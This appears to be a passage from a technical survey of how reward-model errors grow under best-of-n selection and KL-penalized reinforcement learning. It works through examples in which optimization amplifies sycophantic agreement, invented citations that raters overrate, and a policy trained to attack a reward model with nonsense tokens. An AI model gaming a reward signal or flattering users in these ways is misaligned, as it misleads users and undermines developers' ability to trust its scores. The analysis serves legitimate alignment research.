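With e = 0.02 and c = 0.1, the error term is 0.22, so raters must favor agreement about 56% of the time in every mixed comparison to guarantee a positive gap. If some comparisons are as lopsided as 99 to 1, then c = 0.01, the error term rises to 2.02, and the required preference rises to about 88%. The guarantee weakens because, near 0% and 100%, a small error in probability corresponds to a large error in score.

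The paper also gives an example in which a poor fit reverses the sign, with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d. Raters choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% and c over b 64%. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. B is positive (0.316) because raters prefer b to d so strongly, but the mean reward gap under the best-fitting scores is negative (−0.066).

Cycles and other inconsistencies can arise when a dataset pools people with different tastes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such a mixture ranks answers by Borda count, which measures how often an answer beats the alternatives on average. In the four-answer example, d makes up only 10% of the base policy's answers, so b gains little from beating it. Answer c does better against a typical alternative, so it gets the highest score.

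Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor agreement with a false belief because it feels more supportive or because they hold the same belief. They conjecture that the effect of shared belief is strongest when people label replies to their own prompts. A user who thinks muscle turns into fat is likely to prefer the reply that agrees, whereas an independent rater may know that it doesn't. If the conjecture is right, collecting votes from a chatbot's users would produce a more sycophantic reward model than hiring separate raters, though the paper does not test this.

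### Errors that the reward model adds

A reward model can also be wrong where its raters were right. One reason is limited data, which affects rare answers most. If both answers in each comparison come from the base policy in the running example, only 1.8% of comparisons are between an overrated answer and a sound one. In 1,000 comparisons there would be about 18 of these, enough to estimate the gap of 1 only to within about 0.53. If the base policy gives some kind of answer once in 10,000 times, even 33,000 comparisons would include only about six between that kind of answer and a sound one.

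Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not always help on new tasks. Shen and colleagues found that larger datasets improved accuracy on similar comparisons but often did not improve it on RewardBench, and sometimes reduced it there. In one case, 10,000 examples from a safety dataset produced better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

Where the comparisons leave a score uncertain, the language model underneath the reward model can influence it, even if no rater made a mistake. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the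 Llama version to variations of "Freedom". The researchers found similar differences in reward models they trained themselves. More preference data reduced the differences but may not remove them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models also tend to slightly favor text from their own base model.

Optimization creates another problem by changing the answers the reward model has to score. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, a policy may produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. The reward model still gives them a score, but that score isn't based on ratings of similar answers.

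Finally, because labels don't include the raters' reasons, even correct ones can teach a reward model a flaw, as Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee showed in *Alignment Tampering* (2026). They trained a language model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. Only the preferred answer contained the keyword in 41% of pairs, while only the rejected answer contained it in 0.1%.

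GPT-4.1 had no bias toward the word itself. Between two versions of an answer with similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of similar pairs. The keyword had predicted the winner so reliably in training that the reward model learned to reward the keyword itself. When the researchers mixed pairs with this link between quality and keyword into ordinary HH-RLHF data, a 5% share was enough to make the keyword more common in the highest-scoring answers. They created the link deliberately, and how often links this harmful arise in ordinary training is an open question.

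Asking raters to explain their choices may not supply the missing information. Wu had 50 people compare answers and then justify their choices, but in 200 cases the justification page showed the answer they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. They didn't notice the switch in 91% of these cases. One participant had picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant was then shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information".

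## Best-of-n selection: choosing the highest-rated of several answers

Best-of-n selection optimizes for a score without further training. It returns the highest-scoring of n independent draws from the base policy, so the model generates n answers for every one it delivers. If several answers share the top score, the usual rule is to pick one at random, as in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). An answer's score doesn't depend on n, so any change in the error rate as n grows comes from selection alone.

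### How selection reweights the base policy

Let U(y) be the score quantile of answer y, meaning the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than y does. If no two answers tie, a particular draw wins when the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability U(y)^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, so the new policy is

π_n(y | x) = n · U(y)^(n−1) · π₀(y | x).

With n = 8, best-of-n selection returns an answer of median score 16 times less often than the base policy does, and one at the 90th percentile almost four times as often. With n = 64, it returns even the 90th-percentile answer 12 times less often than the base policy, because one of the other draws nearly always scores higher.

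U is never more than 1, so selection can't make any answer more than n times as likely. The same limit applies to any group of answers, whether or not there are ties. If a group makes up a share q of the base policy's answers, selection can return one of them only if at least one of the n draws comes from the group, so

P(the returned answer is in the group) ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^n ≤ nq.

The first inequality becomes an equality when every answer in the group scores higher than every answer outside it. If the base policy gives an answer once in a million times, best-of-64 selection can therefore return it at most 64 times in a million, however high its score. It can't return an answer that the base policy never gives.

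The reweighting also limits the KL divergence from the base policy:

KL(π_n‖π₀) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The right-hand side is about 1.20 at n = 8 and 4.55 at n = 256. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this expression, long used as the exact divergence, is in general only an upper bound. It is exact when scores vary continuously and never tie. In that case, according to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024), the selected answer outranks a fresh answer from the base policy with probability n/(n + 1), and almost no other policy with the same divergence can do better. This is a strong argument for best-of-n if the ranking is right, but the win rate is based on the reward model's preferences, including the mistaken ones.

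### Caught mistakes vanish and missed ones multiply

In the running example, the base policy gives 90% sound answers, 9% plainly bad ones and 1% overrated ones, such as the invented court ruling. Best-of-n returns a plainly bad answer only if all n draws are plainly bad, which has probability 0.09^n. It returns an overrated answer if at least one draw is overrated, which has probability 1 − 0.99^n.

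| n | Plainly bad | Overrated | Total error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 10% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 1.01 |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 1.04 |
| 8 | almost 0 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 1.08 |
| 64 | almost 0 | 47% | 47% | 1.47 |
| 256 | almost 0 | 92% | 92% | 1.92 |

The error rate is lowest at n = 2, where the one extra draw removes most of the errors. It then rises with n, exceeding a faithful imitator's 10% at n = 11, and by n = 256 nearly every selected answer is flawed. The average score rises the whole way, so developers who monitored only the score would see steady improvement.

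As n increases, mistakes that the rater catches disappear almost at once, because one higher-rated answer is enough to displace them. Mistakes that the rater misses become almost n times as frequent at first, and this growth slows only once they are common. The mix of errors changes faster than the total. Overrated answers account for 71% of the errors at n = 2 and more than 99% at n = 4, where a user who judges answers as the rater does would notice almost none of the errors.

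The damage depends on how rare the overrated answers are. If they made up 0.01% of the base policy's answers instead of 1%, and the rest of the 10% were plainly bad, the error rate would be only 0.08% at n = 8 and would not pass 10% until n = 1,054. Moderate selection can therefore be much more accurate than imitation when the base policy seldom gives the most badly misrated answers.

By contrast, how strongly the rater prefers a flawed answer makes no difference. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so the error rates in the table would be the same if the rater gave the invented ruling 1.01 instead of 2. But if the rater gave it exactly 1, the same as a sound answer, random tie-breaking would keep its share at about 1.1%.

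The error rate after selection also depends on how the mistakes are spread across prompts. Suppose overrated answers still make up 1% of all answers, but occur on only one prompt in ten, where they make up 10%. At n = 64, selection returns an overrated answer on nearly all of those prompts and on none of the others, so the overall rate is about 10%, not 47%. The average error rate of the base policy is therefore not enough to predict the error rate after selection.

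### When a behavior becomes more common

Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for how best-of-n changes the frequency of any behavior. Let g be 1 for answers that show the behavior, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and 0 for the rest. Their Theorem 3 is

E_n[g] − E₀[g] = n · Cov₀(g, U^(n−1)),

where E_n is the average over selected answers, E₀ is the average over the base policy's answers, and Cov₀ is the covariance under the base policy. In words, the behavior becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to have high values of U^(n−1), and rarer if they tend to have low ones.

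The proof starts from the reweighting formula, E_n[g] = n · E₀[g · U^(n−1)]. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average of U^(n−1) is 1/n. Subtracting E₀[g] from both sides therefore leaves n times the covariance of g and U^(n−1).

In the running example, the overrated answers fill the top 1% of quantiles, and their covariance at n = 2 is 0.00495. Doubling this gives an increase of 0.99 percentage points, from 1% to 1.99%, which matches the direct calculation.

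The formula depends on quantiles rather than scores, so a behavior can become more common even if answers that show it score worse on average. In the earlier sycophancy example, the polished 90% of agreeing answers outscored corrections, but the other 10%, crude flattery, scored so low that agreeing answers had a lower average than corrections. Suppose half of the base policy's answers agree with the user, so that polished agreement makes up 45% of the total. Best-of-2 returns a polished agreeing answer whenever at least one of the two draws is polished agreement, which happens 1 − 0.55² ≈ 70% of the time. Agreement therefore rises from 50% to 70%. Weak reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would make agreement slightly rarer on the same prompt, because that method responds to average scores.

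In practice, the average score often indicates which kind of answer best-of-n selection will favor. When Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts containing a user's mistake, answers that agreed with the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Raising n made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

### The optimizer's curse

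Real scores usually vary continuously, and a standard way to model them is to write each answer's score S as its true value R plus an error ε:

S = R + ε.

The error is the gap between an answer's score and its true quality. Scoring the same answer again gives the same error, but the error varies from answer to answer.

Take the simplest case, in which value and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A high score is then just as likely to come from a large error as from a high value, and the expected true value of an answer with score s is s/2. With other variances it is

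E[R | S = s] = s · Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(ε)).

If the error has three times the variance of the true value, only a quarter of the apparent gain is real.

With equal variances, the best of 10 answers has an expected score of 2.18 and an expected true value of 1.09. These rise to 3.55 and 1.77 for the best of 100, and to 4.58 and 2.29 for the best of 1,000. Further gains require many more answers because the expected maximum of n standard normal draws grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n.

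*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. People who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate should expect its actual value to fall short of that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average, all of it error. The errors average out to zero across all the options, but the chosen option's error tends to be positive because a large positive error makes an option more likely to be chosen. A faithful imitator avoids this problem because it doesn't choose answers by their scores.

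Smith and Winkler propose shrinking the estimates toward a prior expectation, which in the equal-variance case means halving every score. The halved score is an unbiased prediction of the winner's value. Halving doesn't change which answer wins, and that answer is still the best choice on the available evidence, although its original score overstates its value. Selection does harm only when the errors behave differently.

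### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed if it falls at least as fast as an exponential. The normal distribution has a very light tail, so an error more than six standard deviations above the mean is over a million times rarer than one more than three above it. If the tail is heavy and the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, doubling t makes such an error only eight times rarer.

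Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whether or Where?* why this difference matters. An extremely high score can come from a good answer with a large scoring error or from a bad answer with a slightly larger one. How strongly the score indicates a good answer depends on how much less likely the larger error is.

For example, suppose half of the base policy's answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The chance that an answer with a given score is good depends on the distribution of the errors:

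| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace errors have a scale of 1 and an exponential tail. The Student's t errors have 3 degrees of freedom and a heavy tail that falls roughly as 1/t³.

With normal errors, a higher score is always better evidence of quality, because large errors become rare so quickly that an error of 10 is far less likely than an error of 9. With Laplace errors, each one-point increase makes an error less likely by the same factor, so above a certain score, further increases add no evidence of quality. With Student's t errors, very large errors one point apart are almost equally likely, so an answer that scores 100 is hardly more likely to be good than one drawn at random.

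Gui, Shao and colleagues prove how the true value of the selected answer changes as n grows, assuming that true values have an upper limit and that errors are independent of them. With normal errors, it approaches the best possible value. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the base policy's average, and with Laplace errors, it levels off between the two. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if true values have no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed enough, the true value of the selected answer can grow without limit.

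The true value of the selected answer may not start to decline until n is large. Gui, Shao and colleagues simulated selection with n up to 512 and errors drawn from Student's t distributions, where more degrees of freedom make extreme errors rarer. The true value clearly peaked and then declined with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, but was still rising at n = 512 with 30, even though theory predicts an eventual decline there too. A score that tracked true value more closely moved the peak to a larger n and made the decline smaller, but did not prevent it.

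Even so, best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as likely, which limits how quickly selection can reach extreme answers. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, best-of-n avoids the most severe failures that can occur in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

### When flawed answers have more variable scores

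Independent rating errors can make the extra draws useless, but in these models they don't make the selected answer worse than an ordinary one in the long run. The rater's errors in the invented-ruling example do, because they depend on the kind of answer.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Even if both groups have normally distributed scores, the group with the larger standard deviation eventually wins, whatever the averages are. If correct answers have a higher mean score (μ_c > μ_w) but incorrect ones vary more (σ_w > σ_c), accuracy rises at first and then falls toward zero. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

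n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Suppose correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers' scores have a mean of 0. Then n* is about 7 if the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.5, but about 3,000 if it is 1.25. Small differences in how much the scores vary can therefore determine whether selection is safe at the values of n that developers use.

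The running example has the same pattern. Every sound answer scores 1, while flawed answers score either 0 or 2 and average only 0.2. Real raters could plausibly produce such scores if they marked down most flawed answers severely but were impressed by a few.

Standard tests of reward models measure how often they rank the better of two answers higher. A model can do well on these tests even though the answers it selects get worse as n increases. The rater in the running example ranks the sound answer above the flawed one in 90% of pairs. Gui, Shao and colleagues also simulated normally distributed errors that were larger for low-value answers. In one case, the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but the true value of the selected answers still fell as n increased.

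### The hacking threshold

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point beyond which stronger selection lowers the average true value while the average score and the KL divergence keep rising. In the running example, the threshold is n = 2.

Their Theorem 1 states that, as optimization gets stronger, the average true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem requires that stronger optimization always shifts probability toward higher-scoring answers, and that the rate of change of an answer's log-probability increases with its score. Best-of-n meets both conditions if no answers tie. Raising n from a to b multiplies the probability of an answer at score quantile U by (b/a) · U^(b−a), and its log-probability changes with n at a rate of 1/n + ln U.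 Both expressions increase with U. The theorem also requires the true value to be bounded, as it is when people rate quality on a fixed scale.

This leaves four possible curves:

| Curve | Effect of the first extra draws | Effect of further draws at large n |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Helpful | Helpful |
| Reward hacking | Helpful | Harmful |
| Reward grokking | Harmful | Helpful |
| Immediate decline | Harmful | Harmful |

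For answers that are either right or wrong, Yano and colleagues show that drawing two answers instead of one helps exactly when a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. At large n, the outcome depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are correct. Reward grokking, in which accuracy first falls and then rises as n grows, could occur if raters usually preferred confident wrong answers to cautious correct ones but gave their highest ratings to a few outstanding correct answers.

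Theorem 1 is too broad, however. Suppose the only good answers are those at score quantiles between 0.3 and 0.5 and those above 0.95. Best-of-n then returns a good answer with probability

0.5^n − 0.3^n + 1 − 0.95^n,

which is 25.0%, 25.8%, 24.1%, 24.0% and 25.5% for n from 1 to 5. The curve turns twice, although all the conditions hold. The proof relies on a rule for counting how often an average changes sign. That rule applies to the average of a fixed function, but the function in the proof changes with n.

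Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a sounder version, in which the best-of-n curve changes direction no more often than a plot of true value against score quantile does. An extra draw matters only if it beats the current winner, whose average quantile is already n/(n + 1), so as n grows, extra draws affect the result only through a shrinking range of top-scoring answers. The curve therefore follows the plot's rises and falls from left to right, though it may smooth some of them out. Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion holds whenever the plot changes direction at most once, as it does in the running example, where value rises from plainly bad answers to sound ones and then falls for overrated ones.

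Failures at the top of the ranking seem to be uncommon at moderate n. Gui, Shao and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. The highest-scoring eighth of the answers was less accurate than the average answer in six combinations, all involving the same programming test.

Developers who know the true value of a sample of answers can estimate the threshold and stop there, which is one form of hedging. But a sample of n answers per prompt can't reliably predict what happens at larger values of n. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. If overrated answers made up 0.01% of the base policy's output, a test at n = 16 would show the error rate falling from 10% to 0.16%, with no sign that it would rise above 10% again at n = 1,054.

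## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty: how far rare mistakes can grow

Unlike best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. During training, the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. After training, the model needs to generate only one answer per prompt instead of several to choose from.

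If developers maximized only the average score, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward model. In the running example, every answer would cite an invented court ruling. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 use the KL divergence for this. Leaving out the prompt x to save space, the objective is

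J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where E_π is the average over the policy's answers. Liu and colleagues explain that developers add the penalty because reward models are imperfect, and a policy that drifts too far may exploit their weaknesses instead of improving. The penalty gives much less protection against mistakes that the base policy already makes occasionally.

### Deriving the optimal policy

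Written out in full, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))].

Since r(y) = β ln exp(r(y)/β), the score and the penalty fit into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The denominator is the base policy reweighted by exp(r(y)/β). These weighted values don't add up to 1, so we divide them by their sum to get a probability distribution:

Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

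π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Replacing the denominator by Z · π*(y) gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof, which goes back to earlier work.

Maximizing the penalized score is therefore the same as minimizing the reverse KL to π*. Behavior cloning also fits a policy to a target, but it uses the forward KL, and its target is the demonstrators' own distribution. If the model can match its target exactly, the direction of the KL doesn't change the optimum. The next section covers the case where it can't.

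Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as the result of Bayesian inference, with the base policy as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. For any two answers a and b, Z cancels and leaves

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(a) − r(b)) is the odds that raters choose a over b. For the invented ruling against a sound answer, those odds are 2.7 to 1. At β = 1, training multiplies the base policy's odds by the raters' odds. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the raters' odds to the tenth power, or about 22,000. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each favoring the ruling by 2.7 to 1, would justify a factor that large, but here there is only one, and it reflects a mistake that the raters share.

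### The running example under the penalty

With scores of 0 for plainly bad answers, 1 for sound ones and 2 for overrated ones, the formula gives these optimal policies:

| β | Plainly bad | Overrated | Total error | Average score | KL from base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 9% | 1% | 10% | 0.92 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.4% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 7.5% | 8.7% | 1.06 | 0.14 |
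| 0.2 | 0.03% | 62% | 62% | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.00 | 4.56 |

As with best-of-n, the error rate first falls and then rises while the average score keeps improving. The lowest error rate is 6.25%, at β ≈ 0.91, where plainly bad and overrated answers each make up about 3.1% of all answers. Best-of-2 has a lower error rate, 2.8%. A sound answer scores 1 point more than a plainly bad one and 1 point less than an overrated one, so the penalized optimum divides the ratio of plainly bad to sound answers by the same factor by which it multiplies the ratio of overrated to sound answers. Best-of-n removes plainly bad answers much faster. At β = 0.5, the share of overrated answers is close to the 7.7% of best-of-8, but 1.2% of answers are still plainly bad, compared with almost none for best-of-8.

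At β ≈ 0.455 the error rate is again 10%, as in the base policy, but plainly bad answers have fallen from 9% to 1% and overrated ones have risen from 1% to 9%. A test that counted only errors would score this policy the same as a faithful imitator, even though users would believe most of its mistakes.

Neither kind of mistake disappears. Because exp(r(y)/β) is always positive, every answer the base policy can give keeps some probability at the optimum. An answer the base policy never gives keeps zero probability, because giving it would make the KL divergence infinite.

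### Why the size of the score matters

Unlike best-of-n, the penalized optimum depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. If the rater scored the invented ruling 1.01 instead of 2, its share at β = 0.2 would fall from 62% to 1.2%, while a score of 3 would raise it to 99.6%. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is therefore safer when raters slightly prefer a flawed answer and more dangerous when they greatly prefer it.

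Best-of-n is nevertheless equivalent to penalized optimization with each score replaced by the logarithm of its quantile, provided no scores tie. It multiplies each answer's probability by n · U^(n−1), where U is the answer's score quantile. Because U^(n−1) = exp((n − 1) ln U), this is exactly the penalized optimum for a score of ln U with β = 1/(n − 1). Since ln U is at most zero, no answer can become more than n times as likely.

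Raw scores have no such limit. Suppose the base policy gives an overrated answer once in a million answers and a sound one otherwise. At β = 0.1, if the overrated answer scores 1 point higher than the sound ones, its share rises to 2.2%. If it scores 2 points higher, its share rises to 99.8%.

Rarity also gives less protection than under best-of-n. In the running example, overrated answers become as common as sound ones when β = 1/ln 90 ≈ 0.22. If overrated answers were a hundred times rarer and sound answers still made up 90%, the two would become equally common at β = 1/ln 9,000 ≈ 0.11, about half the earlier value. Best-of-n would need about a hundred times as many draws to offset the same change.

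Multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so a value of β means little without the scale of the scores. Random labeling mistakes shrink that scale. When 25% of labels flip, a score gap of 1 becomes 0.47, which weakens optimization about as much as doubling β. If developers then lower β to regain the lost improvement, they also restore the advantage of overrated answers.

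With a KL coefficient of 0.001, a reward lead of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, observe that a coefficient around this size leaves effectively a single solution.

They also note that two answers with equal scores keep their original ratio at every β. If the rater scored the invented ruling exactly as high as a sound answer, there would still be one invented ruling for every 90 sound answers after training. Mistakes that raters cannot distinguish from good answers therefore remain about as common after optimization as they were after imitation.

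### The covariance theorem

Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for how the penalty changes the frequency of any behavior, as they do for best-of-n. With g again equal to 1 for answers that show the behavior and 0 for the rest, and E* for the average under π*, their Theorem 1 is

E*[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

Their paper writes β for what is 1/β here, so a larger β there means stronger optimization.

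The proof starts from the formula for π*, which gives E*[g] = E₀[g · exp(r/β)] / Z, where Z is the base policy's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting E₀[g] leaves the covariance divided by Z. For overrated answers at β = 1, the covariance is 0.0478 and Z is 2.61, so their share rises by 1.83 percentage points, from 1% to 2.83%.

A behavior therefore becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average of exp(r/β) than the others. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the comparison is roughly between average scores. When β is small, the highest scores get nearly all the weight, so a few extreme ones can make a behavior more common even if its average score is lower.

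Shapira and colleagues illustrate this reversal with one group of answers that always scores 1 and another that usually scores 0 but occasionally scores much higher. The running example has the same form, with sound answers as the first group and flawed answers as the second. Flawed answers score only 0.2 on average, so weak optimization makes them rarer. But when β is below about 0.455, the few overrated ones make flawed answers more common than in the base policy.

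Reversal can happen even when optimization is weak. In the earlier sycophancy example, a minority of crude answers gave agreement a lower average score than correction, but optimization makes agreement rarer only when β is above about 10. At β = 1, a policy that started with equal shares of agreement and correction would agree 57% of the time. The sign of the gap in average scores therefore reliably predicts which behavior becomes more common only when optimization is weak enough, and the threshold depends on how unevenly the scores are spread.

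For a behavior that the base policy shows with probability p, the change is also proportional to p(1 − p). Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy that is confident in its own knowledge should show almost no amplification, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This conclusion holds only for moderate optimization. Overrated answers start at p = 1%, so p(1 − p) is 0.0099, yet at β = 0.1 they make up almost all of the policy's answers.

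The average score never falls as optimization gets stronger, so a rising score is no evidence that the answers are improving. A lemma in the same paper states that the rate at which E*[g] changes with 1/β is the covariance of g and the score under the current optimal policy. If g is the score itself, this covariance is the score's variance, which can't be negative.

### Independent errors and Catastrophic Goodhart

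In the running example, the rater's errors depend on the kind of answer. If an answer's score is instead its true value R plus an independent error ε, the exponential splits into two factors:

exp((R + ε)/β) = exp(R/β) · exp(ε/β).

The second factor has the same average whatever the true value is, so it cancels when we divide by Z. The optimal policy's true values then have the same distribution as if developers had optimized the true value directly with the same β. If R and ε are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the optimal policy has an average score of 2/β and an average true value of 1/β. Half of the apparent gain is real, as with best-of-n, and lowering β always raises the average true value.

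This argument requires exp(ε/β) to have a finite average. The average is finite for normal errors, but for Laplace errors with a scale of 1 it is infinite when β ≤ 1. For heavy-tailed errors it is infinite at every β, so Z is also infinite and no optimal policy exists.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that with heavy-tailed scores a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy in KL divergence. The name refers to Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The construction has three steps:

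1. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c.
2. Raise the total probability of all answers scoring above t to c/t, keeping their relative frequencies the same.
3. Scale down the probabilities of all other answers so that the total is 1.

The answers above the threshold score more than t and have probability c/t, so they add at least c to the average score. If F(t) is the probability that the base policy gives an answer scoring above t, the KL divergence is at most

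(c/t) ln [(c/t)/F(t)].

With a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so this bound approaches zero as t increases. For example, take F(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10, which raises the average score by about 15 at each threshold:

| Threshold t | Base policy's share above t | New policy's share above t | KL from base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |
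| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million trillion | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The extreme answers become rarer down the table, but their scores grow fast enough to offset their rarity. No value of β prevents this, because the penalty approaches zero while the gain in score remains.

The construction requires the base policy's scores to be heavy-tailed with a finite average. To apply the result to language models, the paper also assumes that generating a token only appends it to the text and that the score depends only on the finished answer. Both assumptions are realistic for RLHF. The paper doesn't assume that errors are independent of true value. If true values are light-tailed, a policy so close to the base can't have a much higher average true value, so the gain in score is almost entirely error.

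"Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that it makes most answers worse. In the last row of the table, 99.999% of answers come from the base policy in their original proportions. The optimized policy therefore makes nearly the same errors as a faithful imitator, except that it very rarely gives an answer with an absurdly high score.

This policy is also only one of many with a high score. The researchers think ordinary penalized training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, which might still improve true value. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold the KL divergence near a fixed target. A policy could then get a higher score by making its extreme answers more extreme and letting its other answers get worse. They argue that this is likely but don't prove it.

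Light-tailed errors can also spoil optimization if their size depends on true value. The paper describes a case in which true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and only middling answers, those with a true value between −1 and 1, have scoring errors. These errors average zero but vary widely, so middling answers get nearly all the highest scores. According to the paper, the true value of the top-scoring answers falls back to 0, the base policy's average. The correct limit is 1, because the better middling answers are more likely to score very high. True value still stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the light-tailed errors were independent of it.

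### The tails of real reward models

*Catastrophic Goodhart* examines whether heavy tails occur in practice, using two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts generated by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the generated texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

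Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that would maximize Starling's score. The sequences they found scored only moderately well, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce them. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, and its average score would be about 0.026 higher. The increase would outweigh the penalty only if β were below about 0.002.

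By comparison, raising the share of overrated answers in the running example from 1% to 10% produces a KL divergence of only 0.14. The penalty is effective against strange text that the base policy would almost never write, but much weaker against a plausible mistake that the base policy already makes once in a hundred answers.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* also reports that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test heavier tails, the researchers raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed scores, with β = 1, and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. As the policy moved away from the base, the training score generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and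 then collapsed.

The transformation doesn't change the order of the scores, so it would have no effect on best-of-n. The experiment therefore shows how much penalized training can depend on the size of the scores. It is less clear that the shape of the tail was responsible, because the transformation may also have made the penalty much weaker relative to the scores. Raising a score of 3 to the 8th power gives 6,561, while β was held at 1.

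In another experiment, the same researchers trained a policy to attack a reward model by feeding tokens straight into it without the prompt, which can earn high scores for nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The attacked model's score kept rising, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary text and still give extreme scores once a policy learns how to get them. An alternative penalty, harsher on large increases in an answer's probability, prevented the decline in both experiments.

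### Where training departs from the optimum

Real training only approximates π*. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimize objectives that are close to the one above but not identical to it. Korbak and colleagues also note that there may be no setting of the model's parameters that produces π*.

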